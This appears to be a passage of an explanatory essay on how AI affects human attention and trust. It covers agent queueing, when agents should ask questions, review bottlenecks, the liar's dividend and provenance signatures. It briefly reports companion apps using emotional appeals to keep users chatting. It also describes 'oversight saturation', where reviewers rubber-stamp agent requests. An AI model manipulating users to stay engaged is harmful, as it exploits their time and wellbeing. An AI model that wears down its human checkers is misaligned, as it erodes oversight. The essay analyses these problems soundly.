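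As computing costs fall, subscription companies have less reason to discourage heavy use, and advertising-funded companies make more profit from each hour of use. Companion apps also sell extras inside the app, so they can profit from longer use even without advertisements. All the apps in the farewell study except Flourish sold premium features. Chai showed advertisements but used fewer emotional appeals than Replika, which had no advertisements, so advertising alone doesn't predict the apps' behaviour well. Six apps are too few to show how business models affect that behaviour.

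OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to trap users, according to Constantin. Outside researchers could check such promises by repeating the farewell test on general assistants whenever a company changes its model or how it charges.

Advertising in a chatbot could also influence what people think to ask. The Shorenstein Center essay describes a company paying to make someone curious about sustainable luxury shoes before they realise they need new ones, though it acknowledges that its picture is probably too dystopian. Personal data added little in the persuasion experiments, which suggests that such advertising would work mainly by supplying many arguments in a conversation the user already trusts. More detailed user profiles may not even be profitable. Capozza and colleagues describe a model in which better data about users matches them with more suitable products but typically lowers advertising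 revenue, which reduces platforms' investment in the free services that attract people.

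## Do AI assistants and agents save attention or consume it?

AI systems that do people's work could give back some of the attention that feeds and companions take. By Herbert Simon's rule, a filter saves attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. In the wording that Conversable Economist reprints, only information "previously received by others" counts as taken in. An assistant that reads 100 emails its owner would have read, at a minute each, and writes a ten-minute summary saves 90 minutes. An assistant that reads 10,000 web pages nobody would have opened and writes a 40-minute report takes in far more than it puts out, but it adds 40 minutes of reading, which may still be worthwhile.

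### Handing over a day's work

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can easily pass Simon's test when they take over work that people already do. An agent that agrees a delivery date with a supplier would spare its owner every message in the exchange. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that even non-technical employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have agents that monitor their email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings.

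People are also giving agents longer jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed, so they don't show how much time anyone saved. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

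Suppose a person can do a task by hand in eight hours, or spend 40 minutes explaining it to an agent, discussing it and checking the result. Delegating the task saves more than seven hours. But if delegating is so easy that the person hands over 15 such tasks instead of doing one, supervising them takes ten hours. Each task still takes less attention than it would by hand, but the person works two hours longer.

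Agents take on work that people would otherwise have skipped. When Anthropic studied how its staff used its coding agent, 8.6% of tasks were small fixes, such as making code easier to maintain, that people said they would typically put off. These fixes may well be useful, but they don't reduce anyone's current workload, because nobody was doing them.

### Where the saved time went

The best measurements so far cover chatbots rather than agents. In a Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots saved users 3% of their working time on average, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Their update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), links official records of pay and hours to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. The earnings and recorded hours of chatbot users did not change relative to those of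 similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

Users spent most of the saved time on more work. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they used it for other tasks, about 30% spent it on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. AI created some of the other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

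*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, reaches a different conclusion. People who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8%, but those who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh infer that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. The Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time they saved. That seems more reliable than asking them to recall how much they produced before AI, because errors in recall would push the correlation towards zero. But workers asked directly may not admit to longer breaks.

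A third study suggests that AI lengthens the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and ranked occupations by how closely their tasks matched the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, people in jobs at the 75th percentile of this ranking increased their work by 3.75 hours a week relative to people in jobs at the 25th. Over the whole period, the more exposed workers worked 2.25 hours longer and had less time for relaxing, socialising and travelling.

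Jiang and colleagues propose that AI makes an hour of work more productive and makes it easier for employers to monitor their staff. The extra hours were greatest where workers had little bargaining power, or where competition forced firms to pass the gains on to customers. These explanations are plausible, but the estimated increase of 3.75 hours is about five times the largest effect consistent with the Danish data. Diaries may capture unpaid evening work that official records miss. However, the American study doesn't record who used AI, and jobs exposed to AI may have changed for other reasons after the pandemic. The Danish result is more reliable because it compares actual users with similar non-users. Neither the Danish nor the Korean survey shows much sign that people spent the saved time away from work.

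### One person and many agents

Agents ask questions, request permission for risky steps and hand over work that someone has to check. Developers largely measure an agent's success by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). If the score leaves out people's time, training rewards any question that makes success more likely, even one the agent could have answered by looking it up.

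Suppose each agent asks one question an hour and each answer takes three minutes on average. Ten agents then take up 30 minutes of every hour. If questions arrive at random and the time needed to answer them varies randomly too, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives

average minutes to clear a question = 3 / (1 − n/20)

where n is the number of agents and 20 is the number of questions the person can answer in an hour. The result includes both the wait and the answer.

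| Agents | Share of the person's time | Average time to clear a question | Average number of open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |

Going from ten agents to eighteen produces 80% more questions, and each one takes five times as long to clear. This happens because questions arrive in bunches, and a person with little spare time is slow to catch up after each bunch. With twenty agents, the queue never reaches a stable length.

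Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. If the person needs an extra minute per question to remember what the agent was doing, ten agents take up two-thirds of the hour and a question takes 12 minutes to clear instead of 6. If eighteen agents find half of the answers themselves, the time to clear a question drops from 30 minutes to about five and a half.

The formula also assumes that agents keep asking while they wait. If each agent instead pauses until it gets an answer, the queue stops growing, but some agents sit idle. With 40 agents that each work for an hour between questions, the person can still answer only 20 questions an hour, so about half the agents are waiting at any moment.

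*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company logged six times as many hours as employees by August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Work on managing agents rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

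The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and some of the waiting presumably happened while people were at lunch or asleep. The growth in management work is better evidence of a burden on people. Hochstein sees it as an example of an old finding in safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it.

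### When an agent should ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows why having agents ask fewer questions can be a mistake. In the paper's model, each agent is missing one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date its manager would accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for it or work on other parts of the task. It can also send the manager a question, keep working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

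In one of their examples, the answer is in the records with a probability of one half, and a single search settles whether it is there. The manager is free to answer in half of the periods. Each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1, sending a question costs 1 and answering it costs another 1. The total expected costs are then:

| Situation of the agent | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
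| Nothing else to do | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with other work should ask at once, because the manager may answer while it works, whereas a search would delay that work. Asking at once raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75% but still lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

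When several agents share one person, answering one delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues measure this with a "pairwise price of shared attention", the extra loss when two tasks share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the manager answers, and each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the agent with the larger loss first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, because the manager is free half the time, so the price is 2. A controller that adds up these prices for every pair of tasks can account for the delay that each question causes.

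The right order also depends on which other tasks are waiting. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task that only the manager can resolve joins the queue, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for the third task. Giving each question a fixed score therefore can't produce the right order in both cases.

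In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's costs were 18 to 31% lower on average than those of three simple rules, such as searching once and then asking. They were just 1.1% lower than those of a more careful policy that ignored only the delay to other agents, but in a separate set of simulations this gap grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents make purchasing decisions, with a script playing the manager. When the manager was rarely free and searching was costly, pricing attention cut costs by 11.2% on average compared with the more careful policy, though results varied widely between runs. When the manager was always free, pricing attention made little difference.

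The model assumes that every answer is correct, that agents never guess, and that the controller has the true probability that a search will succeed. A more basic limit is that the price mostly measures delay to other tasks and counts the manager's own time only through the small fees for sending and answering questions. A system that minimised this total could still interrupt the manager's dinner to save an agent an hour. To protect time outside work, the fees would have to reflect what the manager would otherwise do with that time.

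Unneeded help also uses up attention. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who pays less attention to an assistant each time its advice is redundant. The simulated user made 77% of decisions correctly without advice, 85% with constant advice and 91% with advice only when needed. The gap between well-timed and constant advice was smaller across their standard settings, at about three percentage points. No real users took part, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tuned out in this way.

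### Checking what agents produce

Even an agent that never asks a question takes up attention, because someone receives its work. In a passage excerpted by Caulfield, Simon noted that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it. AI widens the gap by making information much easier to produce. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Someone who spent two hours a week reading that output in November would have needed 26 by June. Much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but someone has to decide which parts matter.

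AI's effect on attention is clearest in code review. Before programmers add a change to shared software, they usually submit it as a "pull request" for a colleague to check. AI Native Landscape cites data from the company Faros in which pull requests rose by 98% but teams delivered no more than before, because the bottleneck had moved from writing to review. It also cites a 2025 trial in which AI slowed 16 experienced developers by 19%, though those tools were much weaker than today's agents. At Anthropic, the number of changes engineers saved to shared code rose fivefold in six months. Review therefore did not limit output there, but the number of changes doesn't measure how carefully anyone read them.

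Security reports pose a similar problem. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), a secondhand summary of a May update, says that Anthropic's strongest models can find tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities very quickly, and that the limit is now people's capacity to assess, disclose and patch them. If assessing a report takes half an hour, 10,000 reports take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years for one person, which is a serious load for an open-source project maintained by a few volunteers. Accurate reports are worth the effort, but false ones also take time to rule out. A project could require senders to include a working demonstration of the flaw, which would shift more of the checking to them.

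Peer review would come under the same strain if AI made papers much faster to write. Suppose a paper takes its authors 300 hours and three reviewers five hours each, so that reviewing is about 5% of the total. If AI cuts the authors' time to 30 hours, reviewing becomes a third of the total. If the authors use the time they save to write ten papers instead of one, reviewers have to spend 150 hours instead of 15. Journals could have AI screen submissions, but this would save reviewers little if the screening AI missed the same errors as the AI that wrote the paper.

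### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and others that similarly concludes that large gains on individual tasks translate only partly into finished output, because people still have to do later steps. The argument holds as long as people actually do the checking. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, describes two alternatives, a bottleneck that slows productivity gains or a "force multiplier" that keeps people employed. The same expert could be both, because having so much output to check makes their judgement more valuable.

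People can also remove the bottleneck by checking less. In the example with eighteen agents, someone who skims each question and approves it in one minute instead of three needs only 18 minutes an hour, and the average question clears in about a minute and a half. The work moves faster but may get almost no scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

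Showing people more of what an agent did does not always help them. According to Caulfield's excerpts, Martin Shubik, an economist on Simon's 1971 panel, argued that full financial accounts don't protect the average shareholder because a swindler can hide behind details and footnotes. An agent's complete log could overwhelm a manager in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says that people are more likely to accept an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

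A better approach is to choose what to check. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention. Agents interrupt a person only when the risk of acting alone outweighs the disruption. For example, someone who reads a random tenth of the output will catch about a tenth of the errors. If software picks out the riskiest tenth, and that tenth contains 60% of the errors, the same effort catches six times as many. Such software would be a filter in Simon's sense, since it reads work that a person would otherwise have to read. But people have to know how good the filter is, and the paper notes that a less capable supervisor, human or machine, may struggle to oversee a more capable system.

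Checking AI's work also takes far less human attention when software can do it. Tests can check a program, but a legal argument or a hiring plan needs someone who understands the subject. People's attention would therefore limit AI most in work where errors are hard to see.

Organisations can reduce the load by changing how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a test of an interface for supervising several coding agents at once, some participants matched agents to tasks much as they would assign research assistants. Training in supervision might help others do the same, but nobody has shown that it does.

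The companies in Anthropic's interviews also described few layoffs but less hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic itself, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%. Many people learn to judge work by first doing it, so firms that stop hiring beginners may have fewer capable reviewers in ten years, when agents will probably be producing much more work to review.

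## Can trust be used up?

Trust saves people the time they would spend checking an agent's work or a newspaper's story, but unlike time, it isn't limited to a fixed amount each day. Believing one newspaper doesn't stop a reader from believing another, and a million people can rely on the same paper at once.

Trust can also grow with use. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that resources like trust can increase when people draw on them and shrink when they don't, and the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1988) made a similar case in *Can we trust trust*. Someone who lends a neighbour a small sum finds out whether the neighbour repays, and may lend more next time, while someone who never lends doesn't find out. Putnam (1994), in *Making democracy work*, quotes David Hume's story of two farmers who could help each other bring in the harvest. Neither expects the other to return the favour, so both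 lose their crops.

Deception has the opposite effect, and it can hurt people who had no part in it. When people can't tell honest senders from dishonest ones, each lie lowers their trust in everybody, and trust then resembles the overgrazed pasture mentioned earlier.

### A market for honest messages

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, explains how this happens. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

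Messages can fail in the same way. Suppose a reader gains $10 by acting on an honest message and loses $30 by acting on a false one. If a share h of messages is honest, acting on a message is worth, on average,

10h − 30(1 − h) = 40h − 30

Suppose a reader gains $10 by acting on an honest message and loses $30 by acting on a false one. Acting on messages then benefits the reader on average only if more than 75% of them are honest. When 10% are false, the reader gains an average of $6 a message. If cheap generation raises the false share to 30%, the reader loses an average of $2 a message, so a sensible reader ignores them all, including the 70% that are honest.

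If readers receive 90 honest messages and 10 false ones and act on all of them, they gain $600. Each extra false message costs them $30 and costs its sender perhaps a fraction of a cent. With 30 false messages the readers gain nothing, and with 39 the false share reaches 30% and everyone stops reading. All the senders then lose their audience, and the honest ones who did careful work have less reason to continue. No single liar could have kept the audience by sending fewer messages.

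The example holds only if easier content generation helps liars more than honest senders. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, build this into their model by assuming that AI replaces human labour in low-quality content but only assists it in high-quality content. This assumption is plausible for investigative reporting, where someone still has to find the documents, but less plausible for a routine summary of a football match.

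Zhang and Zhang also treat trust as a stock, T, which changes at the rate

ξR − μT − δP

where P is the low-quality content that reaches people, R is whatever rebuilds trust, and ξ, μ and δ set how strong each effect is. They warn that lasting pollution could leave a society stuck at low trust. The equation doesn't produce such a trap by itself, since if R stays the same, trust returns to its old level once the pollution clears. Trust gets stuck only if R falls along with it. Hirschman's and Gambetta's point gives a reason to expect that, because people rebuild trust by relying on others and finding that it was justified. Readers who have stopped acting on messages wouldn't notice if the false share fell back to 10%.

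### What checking costs

A reader who doubts a message can check it instead of ignoring it. Suppose a check takes 12 minutes and always gives the right answer. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, each check costs $4.

| False messages | Act without checking | Check, then act if honest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$6 | +$5 |
| 25% | $0 | +$3.50 |
| 30% | −$2 | +$3 |
| 60% | −$14 | $0 |

At 10% the reader does best by not checking. At 30% checking is worthwhile, but ten messages a day now take two hours that the reader used to spend on something else, so the reader is worse off despite never being fooled. People who can't rely on trust have to spend time checking instead, and the day has a fixed number of hours. Someone whose time is worth more than $35 an hour would ignore the messages, so checking becomes less attractive as people get richer, unless the stakes rise as well.

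Sharing the work of checking would save time. A thousand readers who each spend 12 minutes checking the same message spend 200 hours in total. If one fact-checker spends two hours and publishes a verdict that takes a minute to read, the total falls below 19 hours. But Zhang and Zhang point out that readers who check get nothing in return for the benefit to others, so they check too little. Readers must also trust the fact-checker.

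Slow corrections are another difficulty. Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, cut the further spread of those posts by about 61%, according to a study that Capozza and colleagues review. But the notes arrive so late that they reduce total engagement with the posts by 15% at most.

Readers could once check something more quickly by seeing whether it looked professional. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI breaks the link between looking convincing and being true. It cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones.

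Looking harder doesn't help people much in spotting AI-generated pictures. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tried to identify which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. They took about 4 minutes 20 seconds and got 28% of the answers right. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The newspaper presumably chose hard pictures, but its readers are also likely to be better informed than most.

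### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with over 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, some followed by an invented denial of this kind. When the scandal appeared as text, support rose by 0.17 standard deviations if the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and by 0.21 if it blamed political opponents. In one experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to about a third. Even supporters of the other party moved in the politician's favour. The false claims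 worked better than silence or an apology, though another experiment showed that fact-checking can eliminate the gains.

Calling a video a deepfake, a fake made with AI, raised support in only one of four comparisons. That result is less reassuring now, because the video experiments took place in February 2021 and November 2022, before realistic video generators were widely available. The one increase came in the later experiment, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the earlier one. Greater awareness may not explain the increase, because the later experiment also followed the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high.

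A case from Sudan's civil war suggests that people can lose trust in video. Supporters of the army spread claims that Hmedti, leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all evidence of him being alive was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey in which only 52.6% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him believed it was real. The others distrusted it or weren't sure. Many Sudanese had strong reasons to want him dead, so AI may have been more an excuse for disbelief than its cause.

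In court, a claim that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026). A commander on trial for war crimes, for example, could falsely claim that the voice giving an order was cloned. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that such a claim can also shift the burden onto the other side to prove the recording authentic. Experts may need days to answer an accusation made in one sentence.

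Schiff and colleagues expected these claims to lower trust in the media as well, but found no such effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that every lie uses up a shared supply of trust, because participants saw only one or two false claims each, and only 23 to 33% of those who saw none trusted the media.

### Labels and signatures

Labels could rescue the market for messages by separating false messages from the rest. Suppose that 30 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers label 20 of them. Of the 80 unlabelled headlines, 70 are true, or 87.5%, which is well above the 75% at which acting on a headline becomes profitable. Readers would then be right to believe unlabelled headlines more, and experiments show that they do. Capozza and colleagues cite this as a side effect of moderation because it is harmful when fact-checkers miss many false headlines. If they caught only 5 of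 the 30, 74% of the unlabelled headlines would be true, and readers who took the missing label as a sign of accuracy would lose money on average by acting on them.

A label that marks content as made with AI is less useful, because it doesn't show whether the content is true. If AI wrote half of the true headlines and half of the false ones, the label would not help readers tell them apart. But it could make readers doubt accurate articles that journalists wrote with AI's help.

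Provenance tools mark what is genuine. A camera can attach a digital signature to a recording, and software can detect any later change almost instantly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the liar's dividend as the chance that a recording without a signature is fake. Once most authentic recordings carry signatures, nobody can plausibly deny the signed ones, but the dividend rises for unsigned ones.

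For example, suppose 90 recordings are genuine and 10 are fake. With no signatures, 10% of the recordings are fake. If 72 of the genuine ones carry signatures, the 28 unsigned recordings include all 10 fakes, so 36% of them are fake. A witness with an old phone, or one who removed the signature to stay anonymous, would be harder to believe than before. A signature also can't show that the filmed event wasn't staged.

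### Reputation and the known source

The lemons market collapses because readers judge all senders by the average. If readers know who sent each message, they can judge each sender separately, and a liar mostly damages their own reputation. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment tested whether people turn to sources they know when they become concerned about fakes.

A random half of the 17,199 participants took the AI picture quiz, and the other half answered questions about where news photographs came from. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. Trust fell slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall, and the drop extended to every source on the list, from TikTok and X to public television and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Yet over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than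 the comparison group. Five months later, subscribers among them were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, a reduction in cancellations of about a third.

Campante and colleagues explain this by supposing that readers choose sources based on how accurate they are compared with the alternatives. If AI makes every source less reliable but a careful newspaper can limit the damage, the newspaper becomes relatively more valuable even as readers trust it less.

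One of the researchers works for the newspaper, but the visits and subscriptions were taken from behavioural records, so they are unlikely to reflect participants' wish to please the researchers. A more important limit is that 94% of participants already subscribed, and they rated their trust in the paper at about 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no change. Reputation therefore seems to protect sources that people already rely on, but readers would still judge an honest newcomer by the average source. Capozza and colleagues report that people increasingly get news from individual podcasters and YouTubers. This makes the problem more important, because each of them has to build a reputation from scratch.

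### The cost of too much distrust

Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt things that are true. In surveys that Capozza and colleagues describe, Americans saw a true and an invented version of a major political story. 47% confidently picked the true one, only 3% the invented one, and the rest were unsure. So unreliable information may do more harm by leaving people unsure than by making them believe false things. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that people meet misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, while public concern about it is fairly high.

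In the message example, a reader who keeps trusting after the false share has risen to 30% loses $2 a message, while a reader who stops trusting when the share is still 10% gives up $6. The trusting reader would lose more than $6 a message only if more than 40% of messages were false. General suspicion makes more sense when a single false message could cost someone their savings, so it suits phone calls from "the bank" better than the evening news. Gullible people tend to discover their mistake when they lose money, whereas people who ignore honest messages may never find out what they missed.

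Trust in news has been declining, and part of the cause may be the tactics that win attention. In the 2026 Digital News Report, the survey of 48 markets cited earlier, roughly four in ten said they often or sometimes avoid the news, mostly complaining that it was negative and repetitive. Avoiding the news isn't the same as disbelieving it, but Capozza and colleagues suggest that sensational coverage could be driving both. If so, publishers who chase clicks are reducing the trust that other publishers also need, even when everything they print is true.

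Generative AI can't be the original cause of low trust, because no more than a third of Americans trusted the media in experiments run before ChatGPT appeared.

### In what sense trust is finite

Trust has no fixed total that sources must divide among themselves. The German readers who came to trust TikTok and X a little less also came to trust their newspaper less, whereas a fixed total would have led them to trust it a little more. They still shifted their visits towards the newspaper, because sources do compete for time.

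Trust is finite in the sense that deception can deplete it. One sender's deception reduces trust in all senders only when people can't tell them apart. Signatures and reputations can help people judge senders separately, but they put newcomers and anonymous witnesses at some disadvantage. Unlike lost time, trust can recover, but only if people keep taking small risks on one another. Until it does, they have to check more for themselves or go without what honest people could have told them.
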